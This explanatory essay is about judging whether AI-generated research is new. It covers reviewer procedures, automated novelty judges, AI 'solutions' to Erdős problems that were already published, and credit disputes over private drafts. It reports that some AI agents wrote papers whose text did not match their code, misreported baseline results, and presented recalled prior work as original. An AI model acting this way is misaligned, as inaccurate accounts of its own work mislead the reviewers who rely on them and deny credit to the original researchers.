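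In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had scientists set in advance the conditions that an AI-written paper had to meet. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that they believed nobody had published. Nine agents, including ones running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a paper on each. None of the 135 papers met every condition.

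Originality was only a small part of this test. The scientists had given the agents their research directions, and the results grouped originality with the treatment of the literature. A language-model judge found that 63 of the 135 papers fell short in that category: 34 of the 45 by open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and 29 of the 90 by proprietary ones. Some of the 63 may have had original methods but a poor related-work section.

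In 90 of the papers, the text did not match the code. This result matters more for novelty, because a reviewer who compares only the written method with earlier work may be checking a method the system never ran.

### A procedure for reviewers

These findings suggest five steps for anyone who has to decide whether a generated method is new:

1. Restate the method without its name.
2. Write it as a formula or a few lines of pseudocode, and check that against the program.
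3. Search for the mechanism, including in neighbouring fields.
4. Run the nearest standard technique in the same code.
5. Ask the authors of the likely source.

None of the studies tests the whole sequence, but each step addresses an error that at least one of them documents. An invented proposal, "Harmonic Trust Fusion", illustrates the steps. It combines several models' predictions by "letting trustworthy voices resonate".

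Without the name, the reviewer has to describe the mechanism: each model gets a weight, the weight is larger if the model's past errors vary less, and the output is the weighted average. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) uses a similar idea in its evaluation. Evaluators read descriptions of two proposals' mechanisms, without seeing which methods generated the proposals, and answer whether the underlying mechanism is the same. They may also answer "unsure." The paper uses this question to compare generated proposals with each other, but it would work equally well for comparing a proposal with an earlier paper.

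Next comes the formula. Write *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ for the predictions and *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ for the variances of the models' errors. If the weight is one divided by the variance, the output is

(*y*₁/*v*₁ + … + *y*ₙ/*v*ₙ) / (1/*v*₁ + … + 1/*v*ₙ)

Statisticians know this as inverse-variance weighting. As with micro-batching, the algebra settles the matter more firmly than any comparison of descriptions could.

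Sometimes a reviewer can't write the formula. In the 2024 study, reviewers often found generated ideas too vague, and one asked about a step called "Constellation Formation", "how do we do the weighted sum?" In the execution study, one participant had to invent the details of a vague idea, and the researchers dropped the project. Reviewers can't yet judge the novelty of a method that nobody can write down, so they should send it back. If there is code, they should also take the formula from the code, because the written description and the code often differ.

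A search for "trust" and "resonance" would probably return papers on other subjects, but a search for "weighted average, weights equal to one over the variance" leads to medical statistics, where researchers use the technique to pool results from several trials. Some automated judges would not count this against the proposal. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) instructs its judge that a method's use in other fields does not reduce novelty, because the question is whether anyone has applied it to the particular task. That is a fair question about the application, but a reviewer who wants to know whether the method is new also needs to check other fields.

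The fourth step catches weak comparisons. Suppose one model predicts 10 with variance 1 and another predicts 16 with variance 2. The proposal gives (10 + 8)/(1 + 0.5) = 12. A plain average gives 13, so the proposal differs from that baseline and may be better. But inverse-variance weighting also gives 12, and it will match the proposal on every other input. If the program instead divided by the standard deviation, the result would be about 12.5. The proposal would then be a variant of inverse-variance weighting, and the change would need justification.

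Reviewers in the execution study raised this problem with a generated idea called "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting", which its paper had compared only with the simplest baselines. Running both methods in the same code also avoids relying on the system's own account of the baseline. In *Into the Unknown*, 15 of the 135 papers misreported baseline results. But agreement on a few inputs does not prove that two methods are identical, so a formula is better evidence when one is available.

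Finally, researchers who wrote a likely source can often say within minutes whether the match is real. Gupta and Pruthi's results are a good reason to ask them, since a third of the accusations that got an answer fell below the threshold. To reduce bias, a reviewer could send them the restated method and ask how it differs most from their own, without mentioning plagiarism. If the manuscript is confidential, the reviewer would first need the editor's permission. A textbook technique such as inverse-variance weighting has no obvious author to ask, but a reviewer can ask a practitioner from the field instead.

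The reviewer should also read the papers a manuscript does cite. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 papers, has reviewers check each manuscript against its code, logs and raw data. Their checklist includes citing a real paper for a claim that does not appear in it.

### Tools that assist reviewers

Several tools are meant to do part of this work while leaving the decision to a person. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal et al., 2025) describes a tool for conference reviewers. Its prompts draw on the passages where a manuscript cites other work and on a list of related papers it does not cite. The tool assesses how the submission differs from existing research and summarizes the result in five sentences for the reviewer. The list of uncited papers looks like the most useful part for catching a known method, because a reviewer can check those papers directly.

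Another prompt in the same work rewrites the novelty comments from human reviews in a standard form, preserving each reviewer's judgment, so that they are easier to compare with a tool's output. But agreement with ordinary reviewers is a limited goal if they were not looking for a source, because a tool could match their judgments perfectly and miss the same copied work.

The tools' scales also differ on what counts as new. Suppose a proposal applies a known method, unchanged, to a new kind of data. *NoveltyScope* (2026), which describes a multi-agent assistant for assessing papers, uses a five-level scale on which a known approach in a new context can score 3, "somewhat novel". The rubric in *TIGER* (2026), a paper on generating ideas to suit a researcher's taste, does not count a mere change of application label as a new contribution, so the proposal would score near the bottom of its 0-to-4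 scale. Under the prompt from *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, the same proposal could count as highly novel. A reviewer can learn little from such a score without knowing how the tool defines novelty.

The *TIGER* rubric is the most useful of these as a checklist. It requires the judge to find the closest earlier work and name the strongest concrete difference, and it does not treat a lack of evidence as proof of either novelty or duplication. It also allows for standard tools supporting a new research question, which protects proposals whose contribution is something other than the tools. These rules are sensible, but including them in a prompt does not show that the model follows them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and address novelty less than expert reviews do.

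The most direct measurements of how an automated reviewer compares with experts come from Lee and colleagues. They sent scientists three generated follow-ups to their own papers, without saying which agent had written which, and split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms. They then tested whether the conditions written in advance covered each criticism, and whether the automated judge, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the same verdict:

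| Experts' comments on | Criticisms | Covered by the conditions | Judge agreed, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The automated review reproduced about 78% of the experts' criticisms about weaknesses but only 48% of those about quality and impact (the product of the two percentages in each row). The test counts only what experts criticised, so it does not measure the false-alarm rate, and a judge that faulted every paper on every point would have agreed with all the covered criticisms.

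In one case, the expert and the judge disagreed about how a generated paper used prior work. The paper proposed a new way to describe the surroundings of an atom, for models that predict energies and forces. The expert objected that the paper summarised earlier methods without explaining how they had motivated the new one. The judge rated the same discussion as substantive, with high confidence, because the paper compared its method with several others by name. The paper did make those comparisons, and the expert did not dispute them, but they did not explain why the method took the form it did. The judge's reasons did not explain this either.

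## Mathematical results that were correct but already published

Mathematicians can verify a proof with more certainty than reviewers in most fields can verify a result, because a computer can check every step. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. It does not search the literature, so it accepts a correct proof whether the theorem is new or dates from 1947.

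*Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets* (2025) contains one proof of each kind. It concerns a conjecture by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems. In a Sidon set, such as {1, 2, 4}, no two pairs of numbers have the same difference. In a perfect difference set, the differences also leave every nonzero remainder exactly once when divided by a fixed number. {1, 2, 4} is perfect for division by 7, because its differences 1, 2, 3, −1, −2 and −3 leave remainders 1, 2, 3, 6, 5 and 4.

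Erdős conjectured that any finite Sidon set can be extended to a finite perfect difference set. One paper proves that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample. While writing it, the researchers found that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample three decades before Erdős posed the problem. They had ChatGPT write Lean proofs of both counterexamples. Both proofs are valid, but a reader could not tell from them that Hall had already refuted the conjecture.

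Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the statement proved is the one that mathematicians care about. In November 2025 Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the startup Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 124. In an online discussion between Rute, Buzzard and Bloom (2025), the mathematician Thomas Bloom called the proof correct but the problem very easy, and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. Erdős had left out a condition in two of the three papers that pose the problem, and without that condition the answer follows from a known result.

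### What "open" means on the Erdős list

Bloom, who works at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems on a website in 2023. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The problems come from more than 1,000 scattered papers, and "open" means only that Bloom knows of no solution. Some of the 111 problems he moved to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025 had been solved years earlier.

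In October 2025 this usage caused a public embarrassment. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had asked ChatGPT about one of the problems listed as open, and it had pointed him to a paper that solved it. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open", which was true. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". In a reply quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references to existing solutions.

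Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake. "Found solutions" can describe either a search or a proof, and The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* criticised OpenAI staff for using the phrase when they knew GPT-5 had done a search. But the article also describes the search as useful, especially where the literature is scattered or its terminology inconsistent. It reports that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, similarly sees speeding up literature searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

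Later results support him. Scientific American reports that AI tools have helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since that October, mostly through literature search. This looks better than the results for search agents in machine learning, though nobody has counted how many old solutions the tools missed. The task is also easier in one respect, because an Erdős problem is a precise question and a reader can quickly see whether a paper answers it.

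### From 700 problems to four new solutions

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open on the list. The agent checked its own answers in ordinary mathematical language, without Lean, and people graded the answers that passed.

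| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that the agent's own check let through | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as Erdős intended it | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Fifty correct answers did not address the intended problem, often because the agent did not know the website's conventions or because the website or Erdős himself had misstated the question. A Lean proof of the same misread statement would have been valid but would still not have addressed the intended problem.

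For five of the nine answers that turned out to be known, the agent itself reported that the literature already contained a solution. It worked out the other four, and people later found existing solutions. So of the eight solutions that the agent had not traced to an earlier one, half were already known.

Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they searched further, consulted outside experts and published. Each reduction happened because solutions turned up in the literature, not because of a mathematical error. They describe searching the literature and checking that each answer addressed the intended problem as the longest and most arduous step of the project. The last change came in February 2026, after the paper was public. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives the earlier count of five new solutions and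 eight known ones.

The remaining four results are modest. Two answer only part of a problem, and the project's experts judged that none amounts to a research paper by itself. The researchers think other people may well have found all of them years ago and not considered them worth publishing. The most interesting, the result on problem 1051, later led to a more general result that did become a paper.

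### Recalled or worked out

The researchers searched the agent's reasoning logs from the four rediscoveries and found no sign that it had opened the existing solutions. This rules out copying during the run, but the agent may have recalled the solutions from training, which the researchers call "subconscious plagiarism".

Problem 1089 concerns how many points one can place in a space of many dimensions before they must produce a given number of different distances. In three dimensions, the six corners of an octahedron have only two distances between them, the edge and the diagonal. A similar construction works in *d* dimensions. Its points are the lists of *d* + 1 digits that have two ones and zeros elsewhere. There are *d*(*d* + 1)/2 of them, again with only two distances. By a theorem from 1983, no set with two distances can have more than (*d* + 1)(*d* + 2)/2 points. For *d* = 100, the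 largest such set therefore has between 5,050 and 5,151 points. Divided by *d*², these bounds are 0.505 and 0.515, and both ratios approach 1/2 as *d* grows. The agent used the same argument for any number of distances.

Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had already given the answer in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. That paper never appears in the agent's log, but its 1983 sequel, which has a nearly identical title, appears often. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of unacknowledged recall. That is possible, but it seems less clear to an outsider, because the agent cited the sequel for the upper bound, and the construction for the lower bound is short enough that the agent could have worked it out itself.

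Problem 935 is better evidence of independent derivation. The powerful part of a number keeps only the primes that divide it at least twice. For example, 720 is 2⁴ × 3² × 5, so its powerful part is 2⁴ × 3² = 144. One of the questions in the problem is whether the powerful part of *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) can be arbitrarily large compared with *n*². The agent's solution uses whole numbers *x* and *y* for which

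*x*² − 8*y*² = 1

and sets *n* = 8*y*², so that *n* + 1 = *x*². Both are then equal to their own powerful parts. It remains to choose *x* and *y* so that *n* + 2 is divisible by the square of a large prime. With *x* = 99 and *y* = 35, the three numbers are

- 9,800 = 8 × 35²
- 9,801 = 99²
- 9,802 = 2 × 13² × 29

The powerful part of their product is at least 9,800 × 9,801 × 169, which is more than 169 times *n*². Larger primes make the ratio as large as one likes.

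After the study appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's website, pointed out that he had posted the same construction there on 20 November 2025 under another problem, number 367. The researchers reclassified the result in February because of this. The agent ran less than three weeks after he posted his comment, but the underlying model's training data ended before then, and the logs contain no visit to the page. The agent therefore cannot have copied or recalled the comment, although it could have learned the parts of the argument elsewhere. The equation is a standard source of such pairs of numbers, and the researchers say that experts certainly know the argument, which they put at the level of a graduate exercise.

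### Problem 333, with dates

Problem 333 had been solved before Erdős asked it, by Erdős. The sequence was as follows:

1. In 1977, Erdős and D. J. Newman published a theorem on what they called bases for sets of integers.
2. In 1980, a work by Erdős and Ronald Graham posed the problem, although the theorem already answered it.
3. In early December 2025, Google DeepMind's agent identified the 1977 paper as containing the solution, but the team had not yet published its results.
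4. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. To the best of their knowledge, he wrote, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously before any human.
5. A few hours later, another user pointed to the 1977 paper. By Feng and colleagues' account, the correction came from their team.

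A set *B* is a basis for a set *A* if every number in *A* is the sum of two numbers in *B*. A set of *m* numbers produces at most *m*(*m* + 1)/2 such sums, so a basis for all the whole numbers up to *N* needs at least about √(2*N*) members. A set is sparse if its share of the numbers up to *N* shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. Problem 333 is the question of whether every sparse set has a basis whose number of members up to *N* is a vanishing fraction of √*N*.

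The 1977 theorem says that for almost every set of *n* numbers up to *N*, a basis needs at least

min(*n*/log *N*, √*N*/2)

members. Let *N* be 10¹² and let *n* be *N*^0.6, or about 16 million. The set is very sparse, since it contains about one number in 63,000. But *n*/log *N* is about 574,000 and √*N*/2 is 500,000, so the basis needs at least 500,000 members. That is half of √*N*, not a vanishing fraction of it. Joining sets like this one at larger and larger values of *N* gives a single infinite set that remains sparse and still needs a large basis, so the answer to Erdős's question is no.

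The 1977 paper works with finite sets and mentions the last step only as a familiar process, without details, so someone who found it by searching for the exact question might not have realized that it solved the problem. The Gemini agent's answer went through the 1977 argument and cited the paper only in its last line. Without that line, the answer would have looked like a new solution until somebody found the paper.

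Barreto accepted the correction and asked other users to search the literature more carefully, saying he had now "fallen for this twice".

### Old answers, new proofs and known methods

Tao set up a public wiki to record what AI has contributed to the Erdős problems, and contributors revise the entries when someone finds an older proof. How much of a result is still considered new after a revision can vary widely.

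Almost nothing in the solution to Erdős problem 397 was new. Google DeepMind's agent found a simple counterexample in December 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found the same one soon afterwards. The problem then turned out to be essentially one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records. Few people looking for a solution to an Erdős problem would think to search old competition papers, but a model's training data could easily include them.

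Problem 281 is more favourable to the AI system. Neel Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, and Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A user of Bloom's website then noticed that an old theorem by C. A. Rogers settles the problem almost immediately. The theorem does not seem to be available online, and later papers rarely cite it, so an AI search tool had little chance of finding it. However, GPT-5.2 Pro used a different method, so its proof appears to be new, and Feng and colleagues still list the problem among the autonomous solutions.

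Barreto and Price had more success with problem 728, which they solved with GPT-5.2 Pro by 4 January 2026. Aristotle certified the proof, and nobody found an earlier solution. Tao considered this a milestone because most earlier AI solutions had turned out to be in the literature, though he noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs. The number theorist Carl Pomerance then wrote a short note showing that the methods in one of his earlier papers also solve the problem. Tao still credits the AI solution as the first to address the problem explicitly, partly because the original wording had allowed unwanted trivial answers. The solution used known methods to reach a new result, as much human mathematics does.

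These cases do not show how often AI rediscovers mathematics in general. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's database of attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of only 1–2% in early 2026, mostly on easier problems. Easier problems are also more likely to have a forgotten solution. Suppose 100 of 700 "open" problems have one, and a system solves 6% of those but only 1% of the other 600. It then solves six problems of each kind, an overall success rate of 1.7%. Half of the problems it solves already had a solution, compared with a seventh of all 700.

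This effect should be much weaker for famous problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and mathematicians had generally believed it was true. If anyone had already published a counterexample, specialists would very probably have known.

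### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

So far, much more is known about the checks on correctness than about those on novelty. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version at release, but adds that this does not establish that they are new. The title gives the lower number because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair arguments or clarify conditions. These early changes concerned the mathematics. Older solutions may take longer to surface, as they did for the Gemini study, where the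 last reclassification came two months after the run.

OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians, on how to publish the work. The panel said that the manuscripts include solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The word "open" needs the same care here as on Bloom's website, at least for the less famous problems. Mathematicians probably would not have overlooked an earlier solution to the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science that one of the manuscripts claims to settle, but they could much more easily have missed the answer to a question that appeared once in an old paper.

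The released material is of limited use for tracing sources. The panel had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, but OpenAI did not publish them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release includes abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten result families, fewer than 3% of the total. In the Gemini study, the researchers could check the full logs to see whether the agent had opened an existing solution, but an abridged summary might omit that information. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI has set up a protocol for revisions and citations and plans better citations in future releases.

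Searching the literature for every result would take experts a lot of time. The Gemini researchers had eight solutions to trace, and there are more than 46 times as many families here. Specialists could start with a random sample of 30 of the less famous families and look for an older proof of each main result. If they found none, this kind of search would probably turn up older proofs for fewer than 10% of the less famous families.

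## Prior work that is not yet published

The overlooked solutions to Erdős problems had been published, but no index contains a draft on somebody's laptop or an unreported laboratory result, so even a perfect literature search will miss such work. Many researchers now use commercial AI tools to draft and analyse their unpublished work, and the company that runs the tool may be working on the same problem. In September 2026 this led to two disputes, one in biology and one in mathematics.

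### The enzyme system in viruses

On 23 September, Anthropic announced the first result from a biology laboratory it had set up that spring. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system with distinctive DNA repeats, into a gene-editing tool.

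Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* describes how about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed short DNA repeats beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. Anthropic called the system ART. Its function is unknown, though the company says early experiments suggest that it could be programmable, like CRISPR. The preprint had not yet gone through peer review.

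Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times' reporting, he says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement but had not published. Over the past three years he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

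Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

Whether the system was already known does not depend on how Claude found it. Prior work includes unpublished work, so if Mestre is right, the system was not new on 23 September. Anthropic's reply is about publications, so it does not contradict him. "Not previously described in the literature" would have been a safer claim than "novel". The A-Lab's researchers similarly ended up with the narrower phrase "new to the prediction platform".

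Some of the claimed contributions could be new even if others are not. Mestre's account covers the enzymes and the RNA, but Anthropic's evidence that the system may be programmable could still be new, unless his drafts contain that too. Comparing the drafts with the preprint should settle most of this without any information about Claude's training.

### Whether the drafts reached Claude

The match between the two findings is weaker evidence of a leak than it may seem. The agents were looking for oddities, and Mestre presumably was too. By his account, his group had also analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found for themselves. Two competent searches of the same data could easily turn up the same strange pattern. The chance of any particular gene being among the agents' 20 would have been 1 in 10,000 only if they had picked at random from 200,000. Anthropic's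 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which also suggests that several groups were in a position to make this kind of discovery.

Two honest descriptions of the same natural pattern should agree. Copying would show more clearly in arbitrary details, such as a shared mistake or an unusual cut-off. Seeing the instructions given to the agents would also help. If they directed the agents to this enzyme in these viruses, somebody at Anthropic would have to explain why.

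None of this rules out that the drafts reached the model. Anthropic's denial covers both training and access by its biology team, but outsiders can't check either claim. Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models.

### Whether a pattern is a discovery

Some biologists objected on other grounds. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington. He wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

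This objection is about importance, so it would stand even if nobody had seen the pattern before. It also applies to Mestre's finding to the extent that his group had not worked out the function either. MIT Technology Review is more generous. It considers narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few legitimate scientific work, and finds it notable that a general-purpose chatbot did it. That seems fair. The modest claim that Claude found a pattern worth investigating could hold despite both Harrington's criticism and Mestre's earlier finding, as long as Mestre is credited.

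Hunt (2026) described the argument as an ongoing controversy on 8 October, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The mathematical dispute concerns equations for the motion of a fluid. With *u* for the velocity, *p* for the pressure (divided by the density), *ν* for the viscosity and *f* for any outside force, the Navier–Stokes equations for an incompressible fluid are

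∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∆*u* + *f*

together with the condition that the fluid keeps its volume. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and the outside force. The open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. Setting *ν* to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

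Two announcements came within a day of each other:

| Blow-up result | Friction | Outside force | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Euler | No | Smooth | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, 7 September |
| Unforced Euler | No | None | OpenAI, 8 September |
| Forced Navier–Stokes | Yes | Smooth | OpenAI, 8 September |

Buckmaster is a mathematician at New York University. Alpöge works at Anthropic, but both say the collaboration was personal. They used several language models, including Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and kept their drafts in Codex throughout the project.

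OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and they assigned agents that ran an unreleased model to all the open ones. About 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and it recognises the pair's priority on forced Euler.

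Buckmaster, by contrast, says that OpenAI turned to the problem after hearing of his progress, and that he got no answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on his Codex sessions. He also says that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off a joint paper. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports that Bubeck disputes this, and in Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* he calls the allegations "false and inflammatory". About the drafts, Buckmaster wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything," as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

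Unlike Mestre, Buckmaster does not claim he already had the result his rival announced. He and Alpöge had not solved the full Navier–Stokes problem, so their drafts do not make OpenAI's result any less new. The dispute is about what influenced the result and who deserves credit for it.

### What the similarity shows

OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result is for the unforced case. This is a reasonable point about Euler, but Buckmaster became suspicious because of the Navier–Stokes result, which uses a smooth external force. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* says this is the same broad approach as the pair's and that, according to Buckmaster, almost nobody else was working on it.

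Public sources could explain the shared approach. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had developed the strategy. Buckmaster also credits them with the basic idea. OpenAI's agents could read a cached copy of the internet. The official problem also allows a smooth force in two of its four versions, the two that call for a blow-up. OpenAI says it assigned all four versions to different groups.

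The similarity therefore looks more suspicious if the agents were unlikely to succeed by this route without the drafts. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the drafts influenced the proof, and that with such influence the agents would have taken the forced route 90% of the time. If they would have taken it only 9% of the time without the drafts, the similarity raises the 5% to about 34%. If the published work made it 60% likely anyway, the 5% rises only to about 7%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the two sides can draw such different conclusions from the same proof.

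The proofs could provide better evidence if they shared unusual intermediate steps that the published work lacks. Finding such steps would be slow, because OpenAI's manuscript has 166 dense pages and the pair's three rough drafts run to about 245. Mathematicians have found it very hard to learn anything from OpenAI's manuscript, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Even a shared step might come from the tools, since both sides used OpenAI models, and similar models can give two users the same suggestion even if neither has seen the other's work.

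### Two denials

In its first statement, on 8 September, OpenAI said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but called this unlikely. The next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the company told the New York Times that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, even through training.

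The second statement is much stronger but narrower. It goes back two months from 9 September, to early July. Buckmaster dates the forced Euler result to 15 August, so the denial covers the drafts that mattered most. But he and Alpöge had been working for most of a year, and the statement leaves out Buckmaster's older prompts and all of Alpöge's. The two statements are compatible if the remaining possibility concerns those prompts.

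Removing a name from a draft would not help much here. It protects a person's privacy, but the value of a mathematical draft is in its argument, which stays the same.

Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that no evidence proves the private drafts were used to train the model. The question was still open two months after the announcements. Im (2026), in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, a legal analysis published in November, calls the concern plausible despite OpenAI's denial, mainly because researchers now put so much unpublished work into these tools. This shows that OpenAI had an opportunity to use such work, but not that it did.

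One undisputed influence is a rumour that, by OpenAI's own account, prompted the whole effort and that OpenAI later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Even without seeing a proof, a competitor who hears that a problem has been solved learns that it can be solved and that there is little time left. Understanding AI argues that mathematicians consider it bad form to hear of a colleague's promising early results and then race to finish first, because if everyone did so, people would have to keep their work secret until publication.

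### Multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally "multiples", made independently by two or more people at about the same time, and that discoveries with a single discoverer are the exception that needs explaining. With Elinor Barber he examined 264 multiples, 179 of which involved two discoverers. He also thought that many apparent single discoveries would have been multiples if the slower researcher had not dropped the work after seeing the faster one's paper. On this view, once several groups have the same data, we should expect roughly what happened here, where Claude's agents and Mestre found the same system.

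Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, but they often share the credit when the work was clearly independent. In 1858, Charles Darwin's friends arranged for his unpublished notes on natural selection to appear alongside Alfred Russel Wallace's essay. Wallace had sent Darwin the essay, but Darwin could show that his own ideas were older because he had sent an outline to a correspondent the year before. Some journals also relax the rule. *PLOS Biology*, for example, will consider a paper submitted up to six months after a competing one appears.

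These customs work best when each side can show what it knew and whether it had access to the other's work. That is harder when a company runs the tool a researcher uses. The company may be technically able to read the researcher's drafts, but the researcher cannot read the company's. The company also holds nearly all the evidence about whether it read them. In an ordinary dispute, letters or a conference programme may show whether rivals were in contact. Here the two sides were certainly in contact through the tool, and the question is what happened to the information afterwards.

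The difference in resources between OpenAI and a university group also matters. OpenAI representatives said at a news conference that an effort like theirs would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. A university group that hears a rumour might need months to catch up, which gives the original researchers time to finish, but OpenAI needed less than a week.

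### Evidence that could settle such cases

No single record would answer every question.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | What the researchers knew, and when | Whether the company received or used it |
| Training-data records | Whether the drafts, or data derived from them, went into training | Whether they affected the result |
| Access logs | Whether staff or agents opened the drafts | What people heard by word of mouth |
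| Full prompts and agent transcripts | Whether an idea came from an instruction or a retrieved page | What the model recalled from training |
| A rerun with a model trained without the drafts | Whether the system can succeed without them | Why it failed, if it fails |

Dated drafts take the least effort of these, and researchers can prepare them in advance. Because a file's date is easy to change, a researcher can compute a cryptographic hash of the draft and post it publicly. The hash is a short code that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. It reveals nothing about the draft, but the researcher can later use it to prove that the draft existed on that day. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it two years later.

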